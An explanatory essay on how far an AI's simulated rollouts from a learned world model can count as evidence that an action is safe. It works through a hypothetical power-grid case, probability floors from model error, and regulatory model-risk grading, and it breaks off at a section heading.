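# How Much Simulated Rehearsal Should Count as Evidence That an AI Action Is Safe

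## What it means for an AI to rehearse an action

A world model is a learned model that predicts the result of an action in a given situation. An AI system with a world model can try an action in it and look at the predicted result before acting. It can also show the predicted result to someone else as a reason to let it act. This second use is risky because a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of how such models fail.

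*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds such models, traces the idea back to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people think by trying things out on a miniature model of the world in their heads. Neural-network researchers took it up in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The technical meaning comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its textbooks describe a loop in which an agent takes an action that changes the state of the world, meaning the complete condition of everything in it at that moment. The agent then chooses its next action from observations, such as sensor readings or the pixels of a camera image, because it never sees the state itself.

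A policy is the rule by which an AI system or robot chooses its actions. The Qwen Team at Alibaba, in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), put the difference compactly: a policy goes from a state to an action, and a world model goes from a state and an action to the state that comes next. A planner is the part of a system that compares candidate actions by their predicted outcomes and picks one. (World Labs uses "planner" more loosely, for anything that turns an observation and a goal into an action, so some of what it calls planners are policies in the sense used here.)

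### One rollout, step by step

An AI rehearses an action by running simulations of it before deciding whether to take it. Each simulation, called a rollout, is a sequence of actions and consequences that a computer produces by running a model forward step by step.

Suppose that an AI system operates a power grid, a storm will pass over within twelve hours, and the system is considering whether to open a transmission line, meaning to switch it out of service. The rollout starts from the observed voltages, the power flowing on each line, and the weather forecast. These observations are always incomplete. For example, a cracked insulator may not show up in any reading. So the model condenses the history of readings and past actions into an internal state, usually written *z*, which is its estimate of the grid's present condition. Wang and colleagues stress that this estimate need not equal the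 physical state. Two histories can look the same for predicting reward and still differ in the one variable that determines whether an action is safe.

Next comes the candidate action, *a*. The model takes the internal state and the action and returns a probability distribution over what follows:

*p*(*z*ₜ₊₁ | *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Many models also predict the next observations, a reward, a safety penalty, and whether an event such as a blackout has ended the sequence. The computer draws one next state from the distribution and feeds it back into the model with the next action. If each step represents five minutes, a twelve-hour rollout has a horizon of 144 steps. Only the starting state is estimated from real readings, so from the second step on, the model predicts from its own predictions.

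At the horizon, the system scores the sequence by adding up the predicted rewards and penalties or by recording whether a blackout occurred. A planner does the same for the alternatives, such as leaving the line in service or opening a different one, and takes the action with the best score. Because the next state is drawn at random, the same action can turn out differently in another rollout. For example, a gust might bring down a neighbouring line at step 40 in one rollout but not in another. Some world models have no randomness, so repeating a rollout from the same start gives the same result.

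### What the model can consist of

Latent world models compress camera images or other readings into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change. *PlaNet* and *Dreamer* were early examples, and *LaLa-World* (2026) lists V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM among the current ones, which mostly learn from simulated or robot trajectories. These models are fast, which helps when a planner has many candidate actions to compare, but they are hard to check because the numbers do not show which physical facts the compression kept. MuZero, which plans by tree search, goes further by predicting only what helps it choose good moves, without reconstructing its observations. Such a model could leave out a hazard that never affected the reward in training, without anyone noticing.

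Other world models generate video. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* produces photorealistic scenes from text and image prompts, and a user can move through them and change them in real time. Google announced it in October 2026 as a research preview for selected testers (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). A person can at least watch a video rollout, but its appearance is a poor guide to whether the physics is right. World Labs gives the example of a generated drone shot whose buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through the streets below. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, counts a system as a world model only if its predictions support something a policy needs, such as control, planning or evaluation. Generating plausible video is not enough.

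A language model can also rehearse an action by describing in words what would happen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey these text world models, which take a situation and a candidate action and write out the web page, terminal output or user reply that would result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned from more than ten million recorded interactions across seven kinds of computer environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. In one of its examples, an agent runs a Python script and the model predicts the whole error message, including that the computer runs out of memory. Anyone can read such a prediction, but free-form text does little to enforce consistency, so a description can contradict itself a few steps later.

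An engineer's simulator differs in kind from a learned model, even where their outputs look similar. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses one for a grid of 1,659 substations and 1,338 power lines, with historical data from a case of the grid operator TenneT. The simulator computes power flows from a simplified, linear version of the equations that govern alternating current. This makes it somewhat less accurate, but an engineer can list what it leaves out (chiefly voltage differences and reactive power) and judge whether that matters for the decision at hand. A learned model comes with no such list. According to Wang and colleagues, a physics simulator may come with stated conditions under which it is valid, while a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises from them. Li and colleagues describe mixed cases,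 in which a language model writes a program that others can inspect and rerun, and the program makes the predictions.

People also confuse world models with digital twins. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin as a virtual counterpart of a particular system that continually takes in data from that system, has predictive capability and informs decisions about it. The twin's predictions therefore lead to changes in the system itself. A twin of a grid could contain physical equations, a learned model, or both. It is a twin because it has a live connection to one particular grid, whereas a world model may have learned from many grids and have a live connection to none. Fresh data give a rollout a better starting point, but they help much less with predicting the effects of an action rarely taken on that grid.

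### Three uses, and the claims they produce

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways of using a world model, each of which supports different conclusions about a single action.

In planning, the system consults the model just before it acts. Li and colleagues describe the usual pattern as propose, simulate, score. The agent proposes several candidate actions, the model predicts the consequence of each, and a scoring rule selects one. This shows only that the chosen action scored better than the others the planner tried, and they could all be bad. The result becomes a claim of safety when the planner also discards every candidate with a predicted harm, or when someone offers the chosen action's rollouts as a reason to go ahead.

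Learning from imagination happens earlier, during training. Developers have a policy practise on the model's rollouts instead of, or alongside, the real environment, as in *Dreamer*. The policy may no longer consult the model when it acts. This training does not establish that a particular action is safe, and errors in the imagined experience can persist in the policy's behaviour.

The remaining use is evaluation. The model runs a policy through many simulated situations and ranks or grades its behaviour, without issuing any actions itself. The result describes the policy's behaviour over a range of conditions, roughly as a driving test does for a driver. When the evaluation covers only one proposed action, it becomes a gate. Li and colleagues describe world models that predict the outcome of each action and let the agent commit to it only when the prediction indicates success. Such a gate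 is one form of safety filter, a component that blocks or replaces a proposed action when it predicts harm. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested gates that either admit a language-model agent's action or send it back for revision, and found that the gates' predictions were still unreliable, especially at longer horizons.

The claim "this action is safe" comes from planning when the planner screens for harm, and from evaluation when a single action is being evaluated. In both cases, the claim is first about the model's world. Wang and colleagues note that a planner can report no violations in the model and still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event.

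### The power-grid case

In a hypothetical case, an AI system operates a regional power grid. Twelve hours before a storm is expected to be over, it asks to open one transmission line and reports that 10,000 rollouts of the action ended without a blackout.

Electricity spreads over every available path, so removing one line changes the flow on the others and can take load off a line near its limit. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) calls this kind of reconfiguration a cheap and flexible way to relieve congestion, and mentions a tool with which even simple changes could cut congestion by 10 to 20 percent. Grid operators still make little use of reconfiguration because the right configuration is hard to find. In the invented case, the system predicts that opening the line will draw power away from a corridor in the storm's path.

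Such a step went wrong in Europe in November 2006. The German grid operator E.ON Netz planned to switch off a 380-kilovolt line between Diele and Conneforde at a shipyard's request, according to EPRG (2024), an energy research group at Cambridge. The *Interim Report* (2006) of UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, found that the neighbouring operators had prepared for the original time, in the early hours of 5 November. E.ON Netz then moved the operation to the evening before, told the neighbours very late, and did not check whether the grid would be secure at the new time. It also paid no specific attention to the different protection settings at the two ends of another, heavily loaded line. The energy regulators' group ERGEG reported that many high-voltage lines tripped and the European grid split into three areas. EPRG puts the number of affected households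 at 15 million. To prevent such failures, operators work to the N-1 criterion, under which the loss of any single line, transformer or power plant must not endanger the rest of the system.

Each of the 10,000 rollouts starts from the system's estimate of the grid's current state, opens the line, and simulates 144 steps with its own random draw of wind, demand and equipment faults. Together they contain 1.44 million predicted steps but no measurements of the real grid with the line open in this storm. Researchers already use rehearsal in grid control. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a line of research in which a simulator checks or ranks grid actions at the moment of decision. The invented system differs in that its model learned the grid's behaviour from operating records and contains no power-flow equations.

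The decision belongs to the duty engineer in the control room, which matches how the industry describes itself. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a source of recommendations for its human operators. Language-model agents that call external solvers and coordinate multi-step work are now entering grid operations, but *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) still lists human oversight among the field's defining features. The engineer has a few hours at most, and saying no is not necessarily safe, because if the system is right about the corridor, leaving the line in service could bring the grid down.

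Engineers who rely on simulations have settled terms for assessing them. Verification is checking that the software correctly implements the intended model and that its numerical error is small. Validation is checking the model's predictions against real-world observations that were not used to build it. Credibility is trust, based on all available evidence, in the model's ability to predict for a stated use. The National Academies' definition of validation is also tied to intended use. This matters to the duty engineer because a model's good record at forecasting tomorrow's demand is little evidence that it can predict what happens when a line opens in high wind.

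The engineer therefore has to judge whether the model is right about opening this line, in this storm, over these twelve hours. The engineer also has to judge how much the decision depends on the model. If a conventional power-flow study supports the same action, and operators opened the same line safely in a similar storm last winter, the rollouts add a little evidence, and a flaw in the model may do no harm. If the engineer has only the rollouts, any flaw in the model directly affects what happens on the grid. When regulators grade the risk of relying on a simulation, they consider both this dependence and how bad a wrong decision could be.

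## What a rollout is evidence of

The duty engineer has a report of 10,000 rollouts without a blackout and must decide what it shows about the grid. One answer is that it shows nothing new, because a rollout follows from the model and its inputs. Running more rollouts only measures more precisely what the model implies. If the model is wrong, the rollouts will be wrong in the same way, and running more of them won't reveal the error.

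This is mostly correct, but it understates what an engineer can learn from a rollout and doesn't explain how much a clean result should count. To work that out, the engineer has to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong and how likely a blackout would be if it is.

### Why a rollout is an inference

In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) discuss simulations that use random numbers, as the grid rollouts do. They hold that people learn about the world either by discovery, which requires contact with it, or by inference, which transforms what they already know. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead masses with a torsion balance, his result depended on what the masses did. A simulation has no such contact with its subject. Its builders supply assumptions, and the computer derives consequences from them in a very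 long series of small steps.

The random numbers make this harder to see, because nobody knows in advance what they will be. Some geneticists who used such simulations considered them much like ordinary experiments. Beisbart and Norton reply that the random draws add no information about the world. Only their distribution matters, which the builders choose beforehand, and a Geiger counter, a roulette wheel or software can supply it equally well. They write out a simulation of a pollen grain drifting in liquid as an explicit argument. The grain starts at position zero, and each of the next 1,000 premises gives its new position as the previous position plus a random jump. The grain's final position follows from these premises. A grid rollout has the same structure, with 144 steps and a learned distribution in place of the assumed one.

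*Why computer simulations are not inferences*, a direct reply, disputes this and describes simulations as surrogate experiments, which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of thing. It still grants that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, which is enough for the engineer. Even if the rollouts are experiments, they are experiments on the world model rather than on the grid the engineer wants to know about.

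The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) gives a better objection. Real experiments often use stand-ins too, such as mice in place of patients, so experimenters also have to argue that their results carry over. And a good simulation of the solar system represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. This is true, but people trust that simulation because astronomers have watched the planets for centuries, and running it again adds nothing to that trust.

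### What more rollouts show

Beisbart and Norton show the effect of repetition by estimating π/4 (about 0.7854) from random numbers. In one series, 100 numbers gave 0.816, 1,000 gave 0.796 and 10,000 gave 0.785. The estimate approaches whatever value the formula defines, so with the wrong formula it would have approached the wrong value just as steadily. In the grid case, the estimate from repeated rollouts approaches the model's own probability of a blackout after the line opens.

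When no rollout ends in a blackout, statisticians can still put an upper limit on that probability with the rule of three. Let *p* be the model's probability of a blackout in one rollout. The chance that *n* independent rollouts all end without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 10,000 rollouts, the upper limit on *p* is 3 in 10,000. If the model's blackout probability were any higher, a set of 10,000 rollouts would include at least one blackout more than 95 percent of the time. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

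Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a result does not show that a drug is harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The engineer can ask much the same about rollouts. A rollout cannot show a voltage collapse if the world model cannot represent one, or a blackout in the thirteenth hour if the simulation stops after twelve.

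A trial of 10,000 patients puts a bound on our estimate of the side effect's real rate because the patients are sampled from the population the doctors care about, whereas 10,000 rollouts are sampled from the model and so bound only our estimate of the rate of blackouts in the model.

The engineer should also check that *n* counts rollouts, not simulated steps. Here it is 10,000 rather than 1.44 million, because the steps within a rollout depend on one another. If the world model has no randomness and every rollout starts from the same state, *n* is 1. Even with fresh random draws, the rollouts are independent only within the model, because they all share its learned parameters and its estimate of the grid's current condition. If the readings missed a cracked insulator, it is missing from every rollout.

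### Whether rollouts can test the model

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can prove a numerical model of a natural system true, even by comparing it with real observations. By "verification" they mean establishing truth, which is much more than the software check engineers call by that name. Natural systems are open, in that modellers never have all the inputs, average over details finer than the model's scale, and rely on measurements that rest on further assumptions. Several different models can fit the same observations, and two errors in one model can cancel out and make it look correct. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but a successful one only makes the model more likely to be true. A large and varied set of successes raises that likelihood more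 than a few similar ones.

Their most striking evidence comes from hydrology. Groundwater modellers adjust a model until it reproduces past measurements, then use it to forecast. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that later compared such forecasts with what had happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically the modellers had misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate a change in it, and several had used records too short to show the range of natural conditions. Five cases is a small sample, and aquifers differ from power grids. But these models had at least matched real data before anyone relied on them, and a clean set of rollouts does not show that the simulator has done the same.

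The philosopher Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks "confirming the model" is the wrong aim. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, and a user told that a model has passed its tests may trust it on questions where those assumptions matter. Parker proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, with particular users, methods and circumstances. For example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane, to predict whether the surge at certain places will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. They can test its adequacy for this purpose directly by running it on a sample of such occasions and checking how often it is right.

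This makes the engineer's problem smaller than Oreskes and colleagues would suggest. The world model can be wrong about many other things as long as it correctly predicts whether opening this line in a storm leads to a blackout within twelve hours. But someone still has to find out what the grid did on comparable occasions, which a rollout cannot show.

Comparing rollouts with knowledge from other sources can sometimes expose a bad model. If the region uses more power in a rollout than its plants, batteries and connections can supply, the engineer knows that something is wrong without waiting for the storm. But a model that passes every such check may still be wrong about something nobody thought to check.

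*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a case of this from nuclear weapons research. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error, because every repetition would have left out lithium-7 too.

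### What an engineer can still learn from rollouts

A result that follows from assumptions can still be new knowledge if nobody had drawn the inference before, as Beisbart and Norton acknowledge. They mention Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, for which a computer solved about 100,000 optimisation problems. Similarly, an engineer may know the rating of every line in the region and not see that opening one of them will overload another, far away, once the wind drops. If the rollouts show this, the engineer has learned something useful and can check it with a conventional power-flow study.

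Philosophers disagree about whether simulations can surprise us in the same way experiments do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parke points out that simulations often surprise the people who run them, partly because those people did not always write all of the code. Currie replies that an experiment can surprise in a further way, because it brings theory into contact with the world. Currie's distinction is the one that matters in the control room, because a rollout can surprise the engineer with a consequence of the model, but the engineer needs other evidence to discover that the model is wrong.

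A rollout also reflects the data its model learned from. If the grid model learned from ten years of operating records, its prediction draws on what those records suggest about opening the line. For an engineer who has not studied the records, that prediction is new evidence. But all 10,000 rollouts draw on the same records, so running more of them does not add to this evidence. If operators opened this line four times in those years, always in calm weather, the rollouts rest on those four openings and whatever the model learned from other lines. An engineer who cites the records and the rollouts as separate reasons to go ahead is also counting the same evidence twice.

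How much the data can support depends on the kind of model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, scientists mostly use conventional simulations where they have established theory and know something about causes, and often use machine learning where they do not. An engineer who trusts a power-flow simulator is therefore relying on equations that have held up on other grids and in laboratories, whereas the invented system has no such equations.

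### The probability of harm, with the model in doubt

To put these considerations into numbers, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg imagine a report that gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

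The same reasoning applies to rollouts:

P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". "Right" means accurate enough for the decision, so that the model's probability of a blackout is close to the real one.

By the rule of three, the probability of a blackout if the model is right is at most about 0.0003. Suppose the engineer thinks that there is a 5 percent chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, and a 20 percent chance of a blackout if it is. Then:

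0.0003 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.000285 + 0.01 ≈ 0.0103

The total is about 1 percent, and some 97 percent of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. More rollouts can reduce only the remainder:

| Rollouts, all without a blackout | Upper limit if the model is right | Total probability of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
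| 10 million | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

With these numbers, the chance that the model is wrong adds more to the total than everything else does after about 300 rollouts. The totals are slightly too high because 3/*n* is an upper limit, but using a best estimate instead would not change the 1 percent floor.

A clean result can be a reason to trust the model less. Suppose the most likely fault is that the model cannot produce a blackout at all, perhaps because its training records contain none, so a faulty model always gives a clean result. Suppose also that, before seeing any rollouts, the engineer gave a sound model a 50 percent chance of showing at least one blackout in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, the clean result then raises the probability that the model is faulty from 5 percent to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 9.5 percent. The total risk nearly doubles, to 1.9 percent. The engineer can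 check for this fault by running the model on a switching operation that did cause a blackout.

Physicists faced the problem of tiny estimates when they assessed the risk that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One analysis, for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States, put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere, which is far more than the estimated risk. The safety case did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was still extremely low, so the flaw did not matter, but nobody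 had known that during those five years.

### Observation as the way to lower the floor

Ten million rollouts could not get the risk below 1 percent, so the engineer needs evidence from the real grid. Suppose that operators have opened similar lines in similar storms 20 times, that the model did not learn from those cases, and that it predicts all 20 outcomes correctly. Suppose also that a sound model would always be right in such cases, and a faulty one 80 percent of the time. A faulty model then has only about a 1 percent chance of getting all 20 right. The engineer's estimate of the probability that the model is faulty falls from 5 percent to about 0.06 percent, and the total risk falls to about 0.04 percent.

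The observations have to be ones that a faulty model would probably get wrong, and finding them is much of the work of validation. If all 20 openings were in calm weather, a model that is wrong only about storms might have a 99 percent chance of predicting each one correctly. The 5 percent probability that the model is faulty would then fall only to about 4 percent.

Blackouts are rare, so direct comparisons may be hard to find. Ord and colleagues suggest looking at smaller, more common events that the same analysis predicts. If overloads and line trips also appear in the rollouts, the engineer can compare their frequency with the operating records. A mismatch would be a clear warning, while a good match would help, but less than a record of correctly predicted blackouts, because large failures can involve processes absent from small ones.

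A separate argument for the same conclusion can also help if it does not share the original's weaknesses. Physicists argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. In case that theory was wrong, they also pointed out that cosmic rays would make such black holes too, and any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. For the grid, a conventional power-flow study would provide such a separate argument, because its equations have their own long record of agreement with measurements. A second learned model trained on the same operating records would add much less, since it could easily have the same gaps.

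The engineer could also reduce the 20 percent, for example by making sure operators can close the line again within minutes. That would make the action safer without making the rollouts better evidence.

### The objection that the 5 percent is a guess

The 5 percent and the 20 percent are both guesses. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to have accurate values for such probabilities, so they use how often careful people make mistakes as a rough guide. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones do. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations. These figures make it hard to defend a probability of error of one in a million, but they are little help in estimating how likely a learned model of a power grid is to be wrong.

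*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends working with such rough numbers, arguing that contested estimates are unavoidable whenever someone has to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The duty engineer faces such a choice. Leaving the possibility of a wrong model out of the calculation is still a guess, because it sets the probability at zero.

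Other guesses would also leave a floor, though at a different level. An optimist might give the model a 1 percent chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, a 5 percent chance of a blackout. The floor is then 0.05 percent. A pessimist who puts those chances at 20 percent and 50 percent gets a floor of 10 percent. More rollouts would not lower either floor. The objection is still a good reason not to treat "about 1 percent" as a measurement. The two floors differ by a factor of 200, and an engineer who would accept one but not the other cannot settle the matter by arithmetic. Finding out which is nearer the truth is a better use of time than running more rollouts.

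Ord and colleagues agree that a wrong model can also exaggerate the danger. But when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the model raises the total. If 40 percent of the rollouts had ended in a blackout, doubt could have moved the total in either direction.

An action can be justified even though any model could be wrong, because the engineer has to compare the 1 percent with the risk of leaving the line in service. If weather records and a power-flow study suggest a 3 percent chance of a blackout with the line in service, opening it is the better choice. If the 3 percent comes only from the same world model, the engineer has to apply the same correction to it before comparing the two.

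## Context of use and model risk

Nobody can tell the duty engineer how likely the world model is to be wrong. Regulators who review simulations have the same difficulty with every application, and they mostly work around it by considering what the simulation is for, how much the decision depends on it and how bad a wrong decision could be. They use these factors to decide how much evidence the applicant must provide.

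The approach comes from engineering. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for assessing computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its final guidance for manufacturers who use simulation results to support a device. Drug regulators have since borrowed the same ideas, and the European Union applies similar ones in its rules for driverless vehicles.

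### The FDA's nine steps

Pathmanathan, an FDA scientist, explained the guidance in a public webinar of the same title (2024), using the example of a metal implant that might crack. Metal can fail under a load that it would easily survive once if the load is repeated often enough, which engineers call fatigue fracture. A stent in an artery, for example, is squeezed with every heartbeat.

In step 1, the manufacturer states the question of interest, the specific real-world question that the simulation should help answer. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. Pathmanathan suggests asking whether the implant is "resistant to fatigue fracture under anticipated worst case radial loading conditions". (Radial loads act towards or away from the implant's central axis.) A question about the model, such as whether its equations have a stable solution, is also unsuitable.

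Step 2 is to define the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering that question. The manufacturer describes what the model represents, where its main inputs come from and which outputs are relevant to the answer. The manufacturer also has to state whether anything besides the model will be used as evidence, such as laboratory, animal or clinical data. In the example, engineers combine the model's predictions with physical fatigue tests to estimate the implant's margin of safety under the worst expected load. A competitor that ran an identical model on an identical implant without the physical tests would have a different context of use.

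In step 3 the manufacturer grades model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong and harmful decision. All later steps depend on this grade.

The next three steps are planning. In step 4 the manufacturer chooses what evidence to collect about the model. The FDA sorts such evidence into eight categories, including checks for software bugs, comparisons with laboratory tests, and comparisons with data from animals or patients. V&V 40 had implicitly assumed that engineers would validate a model with well-controlled laboratory tests. Such tests work for a question such as how much an implant heats up in an MRI scanner, which is very hard to study in patients. The FDA added the other categories because many models have no suitable laboratory test, and a model of a whole power grid wouldn't have one either. In step 5 the manufacturer decides how rigorous each piece of evidence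 should be, given the model risk. In step 6 the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence will be enough. The FDA recommends sending it the whole plan at this point through a Q-Submission, a request for feedback before the application.

The manufacturer then carries out the plan (step 7), judges whether the evidence supports using the model for this purpose (step 8) and writes a report on the model's credibility, separate from the results of the simulation study (step 9). If the grid AI's developers followed these steps, the 10,000 clean rollouts would belong with the study results, and the developers would still have to give the engineer a report explaining why those rollouts are credible.

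### Influence and consequence

The grade in step 3 has two parts. Model influence is how much the decision rests on the simulation compared with other evidence. Influence might be low if the manufacturer also has animal data, and high if the simulation is the only source of information. Decision consequence is how badly a wrong decision could affect a patient, from minor inconvenience to serious injury or death. The manufacturer rates each part and combines the ratings on a chart, where risk rises with either one.

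A participant in the FDA's webinar (2024) asked whether this step tests the model's robustness or assumes the model is wrong and considers the consequences. Pathmanathan replied that it considers the consequences. The grade therefore shows how much harm a wrong model could do, and so how hard the applicant has to work to make a wrong model unlikely. It leaves out the probability that the model is wrong, which the duty engineer could only guess at.

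Pathmanathan also stressed that decision consequence is independent of the model. The manufacturer considers what would happen to the patient if it answered the question of interest incorrectly, whatever the evidence behind the answer. The FDA recommends considering both the severity and the probability of the harm. If applicants could use the simulation to estimate that probability, they could cite its good results to justify a low grade, then use the low grade to avoid close examination of the simulation. For the same reason, the grid AI's clean rollouts can't count as evidence that a wrong decision about the line would do little harm.

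Some models run inside the device, after the FDA has cleared it. For example, software might build a model of a patient's body from scans, simulate it and give the result to a doctor. The model's influence is towards the lower end if the doctor is supposed to weigh the result alongside other information, and high if the result alone determines the treatment. Such software is closer to the grid AI than the implant is, because the grid AI produces new rollouts for every decision. It also shows that having a person make the final decision does not by itself lower the model's influence. If a duty engineer has only the rollouts to go on, the decision to approve or refuse still rests entirely on the model.

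### What changes when the model learned from data

The device guidance does not apply to a model like the grid AI's. Pathmanathan describes a spectrum of models. At one end, scientists know enough about a system to write governing equations, such as Newton's laws. At the other, they fit a statistical or machine-learning model to a lot of data. The FDA limited the guidance to models built from first principles and excluded stand-alone machine learning.

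The FDA's guidance partly covers hybrid models. Pathmanathan mentions physics models with a component that learned from data, and machine-learning models that train on the output of a physics model. The FDA advises separating the two kinds of modelling as far as possible, putting the physics through the nine steps, using the agency's other resources for the rest and asking for feedback early. Its staff said in the webinar that they hoped to offer more specific guidance later. Separation would be workable for a grid model that combined power-flow equations with a neural network for predicting equipment faults. It is harder when a network has learned to imitate a physics model, because the network can add its own errors even when the equations are sound. The invented grid AI contains no equations, so it has no physics component to separate.

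Fourteen months later the FDA applied the same grading to AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs and biological products. The first three of its seven steps again cover the question of interest, the context of use and model risk. In the other four, the company plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. The FDA acknowledges in a footnote that V&V 40 was for physics-based models and that it is borrowing only the high-level concepts. It expects different evidence for AI, with much more about the training data and whether the test data are independent of them.

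The draft illustrates the grading with two invented examples. In one, Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in the earlier trials spent 24 hours under observation in a clinic after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. Nothing else would inform the choice, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high. The model risk is therefore high.

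Drug B comes in vials that hold several doses, and an AI system inspects images of every vial to check the fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

The risk grade for Drug B seems a little low. Measuring a sample is a good way to notice that a filling machine has drifted, but it is likely to miss a single odd vial that the AI also missed. How much the extra evidence should lower the grade depends on which of the model's mistakes it would reveal, and the FDA doesn't discuss this. This matters for the grid, where there is only one line and one storm, so there is no batch to sample.

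The FDA lists several options for a company whose evidence for a model is too weak for the model's risk. The company can add other kinds of evidence, which lowers the model's influence. It can also test the model more rigorously, give it more data, add controls to reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise it has to revise or give up the proposed use. A duty engineer with a few hours could realistically add evidence, add controls or refuse.

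This guidance may change before it takes effect. The FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026 and seems not to have issued a final version since. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, adopted a parallel guideline for drugs on 29 January 2026. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published it as *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), and it came into effect in the EU on 23 July. The FDA issued it as final guidance in June. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the final text does not differ significantly from the November 2024 draft.

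M15 covers many kinds of model, explicitly including artificial intelligence and machine learning, so learned models are no longer excluded for drugs. Its grading is close to the FDA's. A developer rates the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high, combines the two ratings into model risk, and has to justify every rating. When a model is the sole support for a decision, its influence should generally be rated high. M15 is more cautious than the FDA's draft when the two ratings differ, because EMA's text allows the more influential rating to determine the result. A model with low influence but a high consequence of a wrong decision, as for Drug B, could therefore have high model risk.

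M15 also rates "model impact", which the FDA's documents do not. This is how far the proposed use of a model departs from how regulators normally expect the question to be answered. Rollouts would have a low impact if grid operators ran them in addition to their usual N-1 check, and a high impact if the rollouts replaced it.

The FDA is considering a related scheme for medical devices that use generative AI, and published a discussion paper on it in August 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the scheme would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the idea but wants the FDA to refine it. Independence is easier to observe than influence, but a system with little independence can still have a lot of influence.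 The grid AI has to ask before it touches the line, yet its influence is as high as it can be if the engineer has nothing else to consult.

### The EU's limit on simulation

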